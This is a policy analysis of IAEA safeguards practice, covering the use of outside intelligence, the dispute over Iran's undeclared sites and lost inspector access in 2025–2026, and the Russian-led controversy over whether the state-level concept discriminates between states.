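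The IAEA depends more on outside information when a state has no Additional Protocol. Renda, Kim and colleagues explain in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis* that analysts mostly use open sources to check what a state with the Protocol has declared about its mines, research and equipment exports. For a state without the Protocol, open sources are the main source of information on those subjects.

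Open sources may be least reliable for finding secret activities, which is what analysts most need them for. A small enrichment plant is hard to recognise from above. A government can stop its scientists from publishing, buy equipment through intermediaries or hide a plant inside another guarded site.

### How the evaluation group checks the information

Staff check each piece of information before they use it. They compare one country's report of a uranium shipment with the buyer's report of receiving it, and they compare two countries' declarations of joint research. They also check a state's reported depleted uranium against a directory of radiotherapy centres, because some hospital equipment uses the metal as shielding. When an environmental sample does not fit a plant's declared work, they look for a mislabelled bag, a laboratory error or contamination before drawing any conclusion.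 For a published article, they consider the journal's reputation and look for technical mistakes.

The group then compares the streams. A satellite picture may show a building that is missing from the government's site map, or a scientific paper may describe experiments with uranium that does not appear in the country's inventory. The IAEA asks the government to explain. A corrected map or report often settles the matter. If not, inspectors may visit, within the limits of the state's agreement.

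The IAEA's catalogue of nuclear processes, called the Physical Model, grades the signs of each process by how strongly they suggest it is taking place. According to Renda and colleagues, a strong indicator is necessary and sufficient for an activity, a medium indicator is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak indicator is neither. By these definitions, a supply of uranium hexafluoride would be a medium indicator of centrifuge enrichment, because centrifuges need the gas but a country might also make it for export. Imports of high-strength aluminium would be a weak indicator, because centrifuge makers can use other materials and aluminium has many other buyers.

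The group records its analysis in a state evaluation report, which passes through several hands:

1. The division responsible for inspections in that country reviews the report, and its director approves it.
2. A committee of the Department of Safeguards reviews it, and a separate section of the department checks its quality.
3. The committee recommends a conclusion to the Director General.
4. The Director General reports the conclusions for all states to the Board in the yearly Safeguards Implementation Report.
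5. The Board considers the report, takes note of it and authorises the publication of a shorter statement.

The staff and the Director General therefore reach the conclusion before governments discuss it, which limits political bargaining over individual countries. But everyone who reviews a file before it reaches the Director General works in the department that wrote it, and only staff who need the information for their work may see it. This restriction protects confidential information but leaves fewer colleagues who can spot a mistake.

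### The objection to intelligence from governments

Intelligence that states give the IAEA can be forged. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the agency documents about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. The agency examined them and told the Security Council that March that they were not authentic.

Genuine intelligence can also be selective. Only a few governments have the satellites and spies to collect much of it, and they choose what to share. Suppose two countries each hide one laboratory. Three foreign intelligence services watch country A and one watches country B, and each service has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding the laboratory and telling the IAEA. The agency has a 66 per cent chance of hearing about A's laboratory and a 30 per cent chance of hearing about B's. Even if its staff treat every tip the same way, they are about twice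 as likely to investigate A.

The accused government may also have trouble defending itself. If the supplier wants to protect its source, the IAEA may be unable to show the original document, and a government cannot easily prove that a paper it has never seen is a forgery. The government may also have to reveal other secrets to clear its name. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), Iran once objected that answering questions about alleged weapons work would expose its conventional missile programme. In 2008 the IAEA offered to discuss ways of protecting that information, but Iran did not provide what inspectors had asked for.

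Supporters of using such intelligence reply that a government rarely declares what it wants to hide. The Iraqi and North Korean cases had already shown how little inspectors could learn from declarations alone. In 2002 an Iranian exile group hostile to the government announced that Iran had built secret nuclear facilities, and inspectors later confirmed some of its claims.

The IAEA adds that it validates the information and raises the matter with the state before doing anything else. It says some third-party information has lacked credibility and some has been accurate. Inspectors also look for their own evidence, ideally physical evidence that does not depend on the informant's honesty.

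These safeguards work better against forgery than against selectivity, because staff can reject a false document but can't assess one they never receive. Intelligence about country A's laboratory can be accurate even if it was shared selectively, so the main danger is that country B escapes attention. The IAEA can buy commercial satellite images of any country, which reduces the imbalance somewhat, but analysts still need a reason to look closely at a particular building.

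### Uranium particles at undeclared sites in Iran

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. After the exile group's announcement, the IAEA found that Iran had broken the agreement, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council in 2006. As part of the 2015 nuclear deal, the Director General issued a final assessment of the outstanding questions about past weapons work, and the Board ended its consideration of them.

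New questions arose after Israel obtained a large collection of Iranian nuclear documents in 2018. That September, Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. In 2019 the IAEA asked Iran about possible undeclared material and activities. The IAEA (2025) states that it also gave Iran the detailed information behind its questions. The four places of interest were Turquzabad, Varamin, Lavisan-Shian and a site the IAEA called "Marivan".

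Inspectors did not visit Lavisan-Shian, which had already been extensively cleared, but in 2019 and 2020 they visited the other three of these sites and found uranium particles at each. The IAEA later stopped treating the particles at Marivan as an outstanding matter. It did not accept Iran's explanations for the other two sites.

The IAEA concluded that Varamin had been a secret pilot plant between 1999 and 2003 and that containers from there had ended up at Turquzabad. The Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran (2025) answered that Varamin had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial chemical, and that Turquzabad was a district of warehouses and scrap yards. It attributed the uranium particles to sabotage and accused the IAEA of relying on documents that Israel had fabricated. It complained that the agency had published several claims without first raising them with Iran, including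 one that particles at Turquzabad matched material at a declared laboratory.

The samples are the strongest part of the IAEA's case. Inspectors found uranium particles at more than one place, which forged documents could not explain. Sabotage could explain them in principle, but Iran would need to show how and when it happened. In June 2025 the IAEA Director General told the Board that Iran had either not answered the agency's questions or not given technically credible answers, and had tried to sanitise the sites.

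The account of what happened at each site, and when, depends more on documents and images. Iran objects, for example, that the IAEA relied on a single poor-quality satellite picture to trace the containers. If the agency did publish such claims before Iran could comment on them, Iran's complaint about procedure is fair even if the claims are true.

### What the Secretariat decided and what the Board ordered

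The investigation began as ordinary safeguards work, but in November 2024 the Board asked the Director General for a comprehensive assessment of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the resulting report, dated 31 May 2025, drew on all the safeguards information available to the agency. The report concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also stated that the IAEA had no credible indications of a current programme of that kind.

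On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, because nobody outside Iran knew whether the old material had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside safeguards. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

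Yet in its yearly conclusion for 2024, the Secretariat had found that Iran's declared material remained in peaceful activities. Both findings can be correct, because inspectors had accounted for the uranium Iran had declared, while the Board was concerned with uranium Iran had never declared.

| Part of the case | Who acted | Connection with the state-level concept |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing documents, declarations and samples | Secretariat | Central to it, although the practice began in the 1990s |
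| Visits to undeclared sites in 2019 and 2020 | Secretariat | The Additional Protocol supplied the right of access |
| Yearly conclusion for 2024 | Secretariat | Ordinary state evaluation |
| Comprehensive report of May 2025 | Director General, at the Board's request | A special assessment, separate from the yearly one |
| Finding of non-compliance in June 2025 | Board | A political body's decision under the IAEA's statute |

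The case therefore shows how the IAEA uses outside information, but it is poor evidence about whether the agency tailors routine inspections fairly. Iran received an unusually large share of inspections. According to figures it quotes from the IAEA's yearly report, Iran had 21 of the 100 safeguarded facilities in 32 countries without an Additional Protocol in force in 2024. But it received 493 of the 682 inspections in those countries (72 per cent) and accounted for 1,260 of the 1,895 inspector-days (66 per cent).

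Uniform criteria would also have produced much of this difference, because Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent and the ordinary goal is to check such material every month. Iran cites the figures as proof of its cooperation and does not argue that the number of inspections was unfair.

### The loss of access

On the day of the Board's finding, Iran told the IAEA it intended to establish another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June 2025 but cancelled the trip because Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the attacks later that month. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

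The most important unanswered question concerns Iran's highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) puts the stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the attacks began. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Over the next two months, Iran let inspectors into almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, as the IAEA's Director General acknowledged (IAEA, 2025). Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against the country. Iran blamed that resolution and the earlier decision by Britain, France and Germany to bring back United Nations sanctions.

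Satellite images then became more important but could not replace inspections. Early in 2026 IAEA analysts saw regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. The images gave the agency a good reason to ask for a visit, but could not show whether the vehicles were carrying uranium, clearing rubble or doing something else. Iran refused the request, citing the attacks. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped nearly all of its verification work there.

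### Two accounts of the same case

Iran and Russia trace the present crisis to the attacks. Ulyanov told the Board in June 2026 that inspectors had all the access they needed to declared facilities before June 2025 (*Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation to the International Organizations*, 2026). In a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), the UK, France, Germany and the United States trace the crisis to Iran's earlier conduct.

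| Disputed point | Iran and Russia | France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Record before the attacks | Inspectors had found no diversion of declared material | Iran had cooperated poorly for more than two decades |
| Reason for the loss of access | Two waves of attacks and the threat of more | Iran admits inspectors only when it sees an advantage |
| Duties under the safeguards agreement | The agreement makes no provision for wartime | Nothing can suspend Iran's obligations |
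| Effect of Board resolutions | Israel used one to justify its attack, and another ruined the Cairo agreement | They uphold the treaty and specify how Iran can return to compliance |

Russia is right that the attacks interrupted working inspections. According to Ulyanov, the IAEA had verified all of Iran's undamaged facilities by early 2026, before the second war stopped inspections again. His statement that inspectors had detected no diversion agrees with the IAEA's yearly conclusion for 2024. But that conclusion covered only declared material, so it does not resolve the questions about Varamin and Turquzabad. Iran had also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, more than four years before the first attack.

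The Western governments have good grounds for saying that the safeguards agreement remains binding, and Russia does not dispute this. But they give too little weight to a practical problem that the United States helped create. It bombed safeguarded sites and now demands that Iran report where the surviving uranium is, and Iran has reason to fear that this information could help attackers choose the next target. Iran's reluctance is therefore understandable, but it leaves other governments with no assurance about where the uranium is.

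War can prevent verification without casting suspicion on the country under attack, as in Ukraine, where the IAEA still drew a conclusion about declared material for 2025. The IAEA drew no such conclusion about the material in Iran that inspectors could not check. This difference does not by itself prove bias, because the IAEA had lost track of far more sensitive material in Iran and already had unresolved questions about undeclared sites there.

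In September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to have the Director General report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China, which voted against the resolution, can veto any action. Russia, China and Iran said the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

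Inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr power plant that month, but not to the bombed sites. In November, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). Iran also asked the agency to protect its confidential information after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. At that month's Board meeting, the four Western governments replied that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The IAEA still did not know where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was, and nobody had verified the highly enriched uranium for 17 months.

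## The dispute over discrimination

Besides the crisis over its findings about Iran, the IAEA has faced objections since 2012 from Russia and several other governments to how it plans ordinary inspections in every country. They argue that officials who are allowed to inspect similar plants differently could favour some governments over others. The IAEA answers that it uses the same method for every state.

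### How a term from 2004 caused a dispute in 2012

The Secretariat introduced the state-level concept in its annual safeguards report for 2004. In a passage quoted by Bytchkov and Carlson in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, it promised to prepare each state's plan on a "non-discriminatory basis" with objectives common to all states. Governments learned little more for some years. According to Bytchkov and Carlson, the Secretariat briefly outlined the concept in its reports for 2004 and 2005 but did not describe it comprehensively.

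Nobody seriously challenged the concept until June 2012. *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, a VCDNP study by Mayhew, traces the change to several events. In 2010 Herman Nackaerts, then head of the Department of Safeguards, told a symposium that the IAEA's methods still depended too much on fixed criteria and needed further development. He was probably explaining a reform already under way, but many governments thought he was announcing a new one. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance, largely on the basis of American intelligence, and some governments became uneasy about the IAEA's sources. The yearly report for 2011 then described state-specific factors and state evaluation groups in more detail than before. The Secretariat had not consulted the Board about these procedures.

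Much of the information had been available earlier, but the yearly report is long and technical. Mayhew points out that one diplomat in a small mission may have to cover many subjects, and that governments regularly replace their diplomats with people who have never worked on the IAEA.

Russia led the criticism. At the General Conference in September 2012, its delegation accused the Secretariat of making safeguards decisions "behind closed doors". The United States, the European Union, Australia and Canada had defended the concept at the Board that month. The General Conference asked the Director General to report to the Board on how the concept had developed.

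Most of the officials and experts Hibbs interviewed that autumn thought Russia's real complaint was about its relations with the West. They mentioned the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and disagreements over Libya and Syria. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, adds that in July 2012 President Putin urged Russian ambassadors to defend national interests more vigorously. Many of the senior staff who guided the reform had also come from American government agencies or laboratories linked to them.

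Putin's speech cannot have started the dispute, because Russia had already attacked the concept in June. The other evidence makes a political motive likely, but it doesn't show that the objections were wrong. Hibbs himself thought that Russia asked good questions at a 2014 symposium and that the IAEA had to answer them.

### The reports of 2013 and 2014

Director General Yukiya Amano's August 2013 report made the dispute worse. Some governments said they had never seen terms such as "state-specific factors", while others regarded them as old practice. At the Board, one senior IAEA official explained how the state-level concept differed from integrated safeguards, and another said they were the same. Some governments also suspected that the Secretariat had consulted other governments but not them.

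The General Conference took note of the report after what a former diplomat described to Mayhew as "the big fight". It also recorded that the Director General would produce a supplementary document for the Board's "consideration and action". For the first time, its yearly safeguards resolution stressed that safeguards should remain non-discriminatory and distinguished a state's legal obligations from voluntary measures.

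Tero Varjoranta became head of the Department of Safeguards in October 2013 and spent much of the next year consulting governments. The Secretariat asked them for their questions, sorted these by theme and held technical meetings on them. This process led to the much longer supplementary document of August 2014. Some of the most vocal critics received it well, and the Board took note of it in September.

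When the Board takes note of a document, it acknowledges it without approving or rejecting it, so both sides could claim support from the outcome. The IAEA could say that the Board had seen a full description of the concept and had not stopped the work. Russia could say that the Board had been due to consider the document and act on it, and had never approved the concept.

The IAEA General Conference was more positive. It welcomed the supplementary document in 2014 and again in its September 2024 safeguards resolution. In that resolution, it also welcomed the Secretariat's assurances that the concept creates no new rights or obligations and is no substitute for the Additional Protocol, and the Secretariat's promises to consult each state closely and to use safeguards information only for safeguards.

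In the same resolution, the General Conference encouraged the Secretariat to keep implementing state-level approaches. But it also described the 2014 document as part of a continuing consultation, and asked for more reports for member states to discuss.

That text appears to be the latest that governments have agreed on. In September 2026 the General Conference adopted none of its five traditional resolutions, according to the Russian state news agency РИА Новости's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). Life.ru's *Постпред Ульянов* (2026) reports that Ulyanov, Russia's representative in Vienna, said efforts to update them had also failed in 2025. The resolutions also cover nuclear safety and technical cooperation, so their failure is weak evidence of a new dispute about state-level planning.

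### Whether the Board had to approve the concept

Russia has never accepted that the 2014 document settled the matter. In 2025 it told other parties to the NPT that it was still waiting for a comprehensive report on the concept, and that the report should go to the Board "for consideration and approval" (*Statement by the Representative of the Russian Federation Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). At the treaty's 2026 review conference, Russia said that until then state-level approaches remained "merely an experiment" by the Secretariat and interested states (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*).

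Russia can point to good precedents for a Board vote. The Board approved the model safeguards agreement, the Model Additional Protocol and the revised small quantities protocol. Moving away from the Safeguards Criteria affects inspections in many countries, so governments could reasonably expect a vote on that change too. The Secretariat works for its member states, and in 2012 it had no full description of the concept to show them.

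The argument also has a legal version, which depends on why the IAEA used to plan inspections facility by facility. Mayhew sets out two explanations. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer who defended the state-level concept in *Arms Control Today* in 2014, treated the focus on facilities as a matter of practice more than law. On this view, governments were never entitled to it and lost nothing when the IAEA changed its method. Valery Bytchkov, who wrote the 2024 paper with Carlson, told Mayhew that the detailed procedures in comprehensive agreements were built around facilities. He accepted that the agreements' main provisions were enough to support the state-level concept. But if the procedures were written for the older method, governments have a better claim to be asked before the Secretariat replaces it.

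The IAEA replies that the Board must approve new legal powers, as it did with the Additional Protocol in 1997, while the Secretariat decides how to use the powers it already has. Amano described a traditional division of labour in which the Secretariat did the technical work and member states made policy. In the 2024 resolution, the IAEA General Conference noted that the Board authorises the Director General to implement each safeguards agreement when approving it.

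The IAEA has the stronger legal case. If the Board had to approve every change of method, governments under inspection could delay changes that made cheating harder. But method is hard to separate from policy when a new method determines which countries receive fewer inspections. The Secretariat now consults more widely. It explained its revised planning procedure to 25 members of the Board and to other interested states, and asked for their views, according to the IAEA's 2025 report to the General Conference. It did not ask the Board to approve the procedure.

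The concept is also now used too widely to be called an "experiment". In 2017 alone, the IAEA prepared state-level approaches for 62 states, including 28 with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol. By the end of 2019, according to Mayhew, states with state-level approaches held 97 per cent of the safeguarded nuclear material in countries with comprehensive agreements.

### Subjective criteria and secret plans

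Russia also argues that tailoring lets staff bring political opinions into technical work. Staff could do so even in good faith, for instance when they judge how cooperative a government has been.

The Russian government cited South Korea to support its complaint. According to Hibbs, Russia resented that South Korea had escaped a finding of non-compliance after failing to report that it had enriched uranium with a laser, while Iran faced heavy pressure over its own unreported work. Some Western experts agreed with Russia in principle, but many also said that South Korea's failures were minor compared with Iran's record of deception.

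The South Korean case concerned what should happen after inspectors learn of a violation and, as Hibbs notes, was not really about the state-level concept. If the treatment of the two countries was unfair, uniform inspections at their reactors would not have made it fairer. But the case does show why a government might distrust the IAEA's assurances of equal treatment.

In the 2024 resolution, the General Conference stressed that "only objective factors" should determine how the IAEA implements safeguards. A resolution cannot ensure this, but the Secretariat has since replaced some individual judgements with common standards. This weakens Russia's objection about technical capability more than its objection about cooperation and past experience. The new procedure also so far covers only states with the broader conclusion, which are the least likely to have unresolved disputes with the IAEA.

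Because the plans are secret, any bias is harder to correct. Even Bytchkov and Carlson, who support the concept, write that very little information is available on how the Secretariat turns a state-level approach into a yearly plan.

A government that wanted to cheat could use its individual plan to find the steps inspectors were least likely to detect, which is a good reason to keep the plan secret. Member states also want confidentiality for their own nuclear information, and in 2024 they urged the Director General to protect it with "the highest vigilance". A state also has to agree to the practical arrangements for inspections on its territory, so it knows much of the part of the plan that affects its operators.

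These reasons are less convincing for the general rules. The IAEA has long published the three detection levels in its Safeguards Criteria, and inspections have remained useful. It could probably publish ranges for its path coverage goals without revealing how it covers a path in any particular country. Governments could then see how much more attention a two-year path receives than a five-year one.

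### Less accountancy, more outside information

Some governments asked in 2012 what would happen to the Safeguards Criteria, and critics feared that material accountancy would carry less weight. A government can dispute a count of fuel assemblies by repeating it, but it has much more trouble disputing a conclusion that analysts in Vienna drew from satellite images and foreign intelligence. At the 2014 symposium, Grigory Berdennikov, then Russia's governor on the Board, complained that the IAEA expected states to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information" and warned that the Secretariat could become a supranational body for collecting and analysing intelligence.

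Inspectors can do less accountancy at some plants under the state-level concept. Bytchkov and Carlson give the example of a light-water reactor. Under the Criteria, inspectors had to complete the reactor's nuclear material balance every year. This is most efficient when the operator opens the reactor to refuel it, but refuellings are normally more than twelve months apart. Under the state-level concept, the IAEA may wait for the refuelling if it is satisfied with its checks on the other steps on the path to plutonium, such as making targets and reprocessing irradiated fuel.

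In this example, inspectors still complete the balance, but later. Like the longer timeliness goal for spent fuel, the delay replaces part of a fairly certain check on declared material with an uncertain judgement about hidden activities, so the critics are right on this point.

Their broader claim is weaker. According to Mayhew, the IAEA still bases its conclusions primarily on states' accounting reports and its own verification. Governments also accepted some unevenness when they signed comprehensive agreements. As the IAEA's 2025 report points out, the model agreement provides for inspectors to concentrate on material that could readily go into weapons and to minimise checks on the rest, as long as this does not hinder safeguards.

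In 2026 Kondratenkov proposed a stricter rule for outside information. He said the IAEA should base its conclusions only on information whose credibility the Secretariat is prepared to defend in open debate before member states. This would help a government facing forged evidence, but it would also rule out accurate information from sources the IAEA had to protect.

Kondratenkov also called for respect for the presumption of innocence. This principle is reasonable when inspectors draw conclusions, since they should not treat a suspicion as a violation. It cannot apply in the same way when they plan inspections, because any inspection, including those under the uniform Criteria, allows for the possibility that a state is cheating.

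### Whether tailoring puts pressure on chosen states

Russia's most serious fear is that powerful governments could use the IAEA against their rivals. Hibbs reported in 2012 that some people attributed Russia's opposition partly to concern that the agency would base its judgements on intelligence, and that the United States might use those judgements to justify military action. At the 2026 review conference, after two rounds of attacks on Iran, Kondratenkov said that the United States and Israel had bombed safeguarded facilities under the pretext of non-proliferation.

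Supporters of the IAEA's methods reply that an accusation alone does not establish non-compliance. Mayhew writes that an allegation must concern a specific location that inspectors can visit to check the claim. The IAEA has also rejected false intelligence from the United States, including before the invasion of Iraq.

The attacks on Iran are a strong argument against letting one government's claims direct an international investigation, but a weaker one against tailoring inspection schedules. Under a fixed schedule, the IAEA could still ask about undeclared material, and a government could still cite the answers as a reason for war.

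Pressure through routine planning would be less dramatic and easier to miss, because each delay or extra visit could have an innocent technical explanation.

Russia has not always opposed the use of information from governments. Hibbs reports that Russia disclosed information about South Africa's former nuclear weapons work in the early 1990s. In 2002 it gave the IAEA information that supported the agency's doubts about American claims that Iraq had restarted its weapons programme. Russia's objection is therefore more convincing as a demand for better checks on such information than as a case against using it at all.

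### Other governments' objections

Mayhew and Hibbs name few of the other critics, but their accounts show that these governments were concerned for various reasons. In December 2012, Hibbs thought that only Russia insisted that the Board should decide the future of safeguards. Bytchkov and Carlson, writing in 2024, recall that several states objected because the Board had never properly reviewed and approved the concept. Russia's demand may have gained support after Hibbs wrote, or some governments may have wanted a fuller review without fully agreeing with Russia.

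| Government or group | Main concern | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The Board's authority, biased intelligence, political use of findings | A Board decision and stricter rules on information |
| States without an Additional Protocol | The IAEA might obtain the Protocol's information and access without their consent | A clear limit in each state's agreement |
| Developing countries with basic accounting systems | The IAEA might penalise them for lacking expertise and equipment | Technical help and a clear explanation of how the IAEA uses the factor |
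| One state about to move to integrated safeguards | It might lose the lighter inspections and its broader conclusion | Assurance that no factor is a minimum requirement |
| States with item-specific agreements | The IAEA might extend the concept to them | Plans limited to the items that their agreements cover |
| States that felt excluded from consultations | Other governments might have more influence over the reform | Meetings open to all member states |

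The Secretariat could address several of these concerns by explaining the system better. This helps account for the improvement in 2014, when staff answered governments' questions instead of presenting a finished account. A better explanation would not resolve Russia's concern about the Board's authority, because that requires a vote.

The states without an Additional Protocol also had more at stake than Russia. They are subject to comprehensive safeguards, so a change in method could affect their reactors and enrichment plants. Russia, as a nuclear-weapon state, chooses which facilities to offer for inspection. Hibbs heard that Russia had no objection to the IAEA using state-level planning there.

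### Where Russian and American experts agreed

There has been a good deal of cooperation despite the public dispute. In early 2019 NTI and the Center for Energy and Security Studies, a Moscow research centre, began a two-year project on the future of safeguards, in which experts took part as individuals. The project's American and Russian co-chairs write in its results, NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), that they had expected national differences but found "a remarkable degree of overlap".

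Disagreements often had more to do with people's careers than their nationality. Russians and Americans who had worked at the IAEA tended to agree with each other, sometimes against former government officials from their own countries. Berdennikov, who had strongly criticised the concept in 2014, wrote a paper with an Australian, an American and another Russian. They traced the concept to the reforms of the 1990s, which undermines the idea that the Secretariat suddenly invented it. Kondratenkov attended some of the meetings as an observer, several years before he gave Russia's two treaty statements.

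The participants considered the state-level concept valuable but worried that plans for individual states could include subjective criteria. They wanted measurable performance targets to determine how often and how thoroughly the IAEA inspects. Both the Russians and the Americans were frustrated with how the Secretariat had explained the concept. Participants recommended that the yearly safeguards report include more about state-level approaches and targets. Several suggested reviving a classified technical report that the IAEA used to give governments, or appointing a "safeguards auditor".

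The IAEA has adopted part of this programme in its revised procedure, to which Russian experts contributed. In 2025 Kondratenkov told NPT parties that Russia had given money as well as expertise to improve safeguards.

Russia has thus helped improve a method that it says the Board still has to approve. This is consistent, because a government can want a method to be less subjective and still think the Board should decide whether to use it. The American experts' concerns make it harder for Western governments to dismiss the charge of subjectivity as Russian propaganda.

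### Two meanings of non-discrimination

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what equal treatment means. It could mean that identical facilities receive identical inspections, or that the IAEA uses the same procedure for every state, even if the resulting inspections differ. The IAEA uses the second meaning when it says that its coverage goals allow it "to differentiate between States without discrimination".

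Identical inspections are easier for governments to compare. They also protect the IAEA's staff, who can point to the uniform rule when a powerful government asks them to be lenient with an ally.

But identical inspections can give unequal assurance. Suppose two countries have the same reactor, each with 100 spent fuel assemblies, any two of which together contain a significant quantity of plutonium. Inspectors check 30 assemblies in each country, which gives them about a 50 per cent chance of detecting that two are missing. The IAEA also has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a secret reprocessing plant in country A, which has an Additional Protocol, but only a 10 per cent chance in country B, which does not. If the two detections are independent, the chance of detecting the missing fuel, the plant or both is about 75 per cent in country A and 55 per cent in country B.

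| Inspection policy | Assemblies checked in A | Assemblies checked in B | Chance of detecting the path in A | Chance of detecting the path in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same inspections | 30 | 30 | 75% | 55% |
| Same chance of detection | 30 | 48 | 75% | 75% |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real conflict. Inspectors have to check more fuel in country B to give its neighbours the same assurance that country A's neighbours get. They could check 48 assemblies in both countries, but the extra work in country A would raise a detection chance that was already high enough. Safeguards exist to reassure other governments, so an equal chance of detection is a better aim than an equal number of checks.

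The IAEA promises to set detection goals by common standards, but not to give every path an equal chance of detection. It sets higher goals for shorter and more sensitive paths. Bytchkov and Carlson show that the state-level concept is in one respect more uniform than integrated safeguards, the system it replaced. Integrated safeguards provided state-level planning only for countries with the broader conclusion, while the state-level concept sets the same general objectives for every state with a comprehensive agreement, including the detection of undeclared activities.

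Governments have largely accepted this meaning in their resolutions. In 2024 the General Conference asked for non-discriminatory safeguards based on objective factors, and also encouraged the IAEA to continue with state-level approaches. These requests would conflict if non-discrimination required identical inspections.

Countries can still face discrimination under a common procedure. Staff might apply it carelessly to one country or rely on worse information about another. The people who wrote the procedure might also have chosen standards that suited their own governments, although the IAEA reduced this risk by using experts from a fairly wide range of countries. Taxpayers can accept different bills under a single income tax schedule partly because they can read the schedule and check their own bill. IAEA member states cannot read the coverage goals, and they see only part of the plan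 based on them.

The IAEA says it has used the revised procedure in 45 states, with consistent and reproducible results. Consistency and reproducibility are the right test, but the agency assessed its own work. An auditor of the kind NTI's participants suggested could give two teams the same file with the country's name removed and compare their plans. If a country's unique combination of plants would identify it, the auditor could instead compare how staff treated similar delays or similar equipment in different states. Governments would learn whether the agency applied its rules evenly without seeing any state's plan.

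Neither meaning of equality extends to the five nuclear-weapon states, which have the most influence over the rules but are exempt from most of them. Their narrower safeguards come from the NPT and predate the state-level concept, so the Secretariat cannot remove the difference by changing its methods. But the exemption weakens the moral position of Russia when it complains about discrimination, and of the United States, Britain and France when they dismiss the complaint. In the 2024 resolution, the IAEA General Conference recalled that parties to the treaty want comprehensive safeguards and additional protocols to apply universally once all nuclear weapons are gone.

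## Measured effects on inspections, cost and consistency

Governments have argued about the state-level concept since 2012 with few figures on what it changed. The IAEA reports how many countries have a state-level approach and describes the effect on inspections in general terms. It does not publish the approaches, so outsiders cannot see how inspections at a particular plant changed once a country had one.

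### Which countries have a state-level approach

In August 2014 the IAEA had state-level approaches for 53 states, all of them under integrated safeguards, the lighter inspections that can follow the broader conclusion. According to Bytchkov and Cooley, staff finished updating those approaches in 2016 and also wrote them for many other states. At the end of 2018, 130 states with comprehensive agreements had a state-level approach (IAEA 2019). A year later there were 131, or 132 including one nuclear-weapon state (IAEA 2020).

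Growth then almost stopped while the Secretariat revised its method. In June 2024 the total was 135 states with comprehensive agreements, plus two nuclear-weapon states. The table breaks down the 135 using IAEA figures.

| Group | States in the group | With a state-level approach | Of these, with a small quantities protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol and broader conclusion | 74 | 71 | 18 |
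| Additional Protocol, no broader conclusion | 62 | 39 | 26 |
| No Additional Protocol | 46 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 182 | 135 | 69 |

More than half of the plans are for countries with a small quantities protocol, where inspectors have little to check. The bottom row matters more for the political dispute because it shows that, among states without an Additional Protocol, only those with a small quantities protocol had a state-level approach. Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and Iran therefore had none. Inspectors in such countries follow the Safeguards Criteria, according to the IAEA's 2014 account. Some of the governments most worried about tailored inspections had not yet received them, so the IAEA had no record in those countries that could reassure them.

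The 135 states held 97 per cent of the nuclear material in countries with comprehensive agreements, the same share as in 2018. The share is measured in significant quantities, most of which are plutonium in the spent fuel of large power industries, so Iran's roughly ten significant quantities of highly enriched uranium barely affect it.

### Why the Secretariat revised its method

In 2018 the Director General reported to the Board on the lessons of using state-level approaches in countries under integrated safeguards (GOV/2018/20). In 2019 Massimo Aparo, the head of the Department of Safeguards, and his colleague Therese Renis wrote in *Implementation of Safeguards at the State level* that the agency was still adding to its guidance and procedures to make the work consistent. According to Bytchkov and Cooley, the paper also acknowledged concerns about how state evaluation groups functioned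 and how thoroughly they reviewed and documented their work.

The Secretariat began its consistency project in 2019. In *Enhancing Consistency In The Development Of State-level Safeguards Approaches*, Renis and Aparo present more uniform processes as a way to ensure non-discrimination. Without them, a country whose plan is heavier than a similar neighbour's cannot tell whether the difference reflects hostility or two groups honestly reaching different estimates.

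The IAEA's public reports describe its new planning procedure in much more detail than the inconsistency it was meant to correct. The IAEA says that the procedure gives reproducible results, but governments cannot tell how much it improved consistency without knowing how much plans varied before. Suppose that several groups planning for the same country now propose between 11 and 13 inspector-days a year. That would be a large improvement if their proposals would once have ranged from 8 to 16, but a modest one if the old range was 10 to 14.

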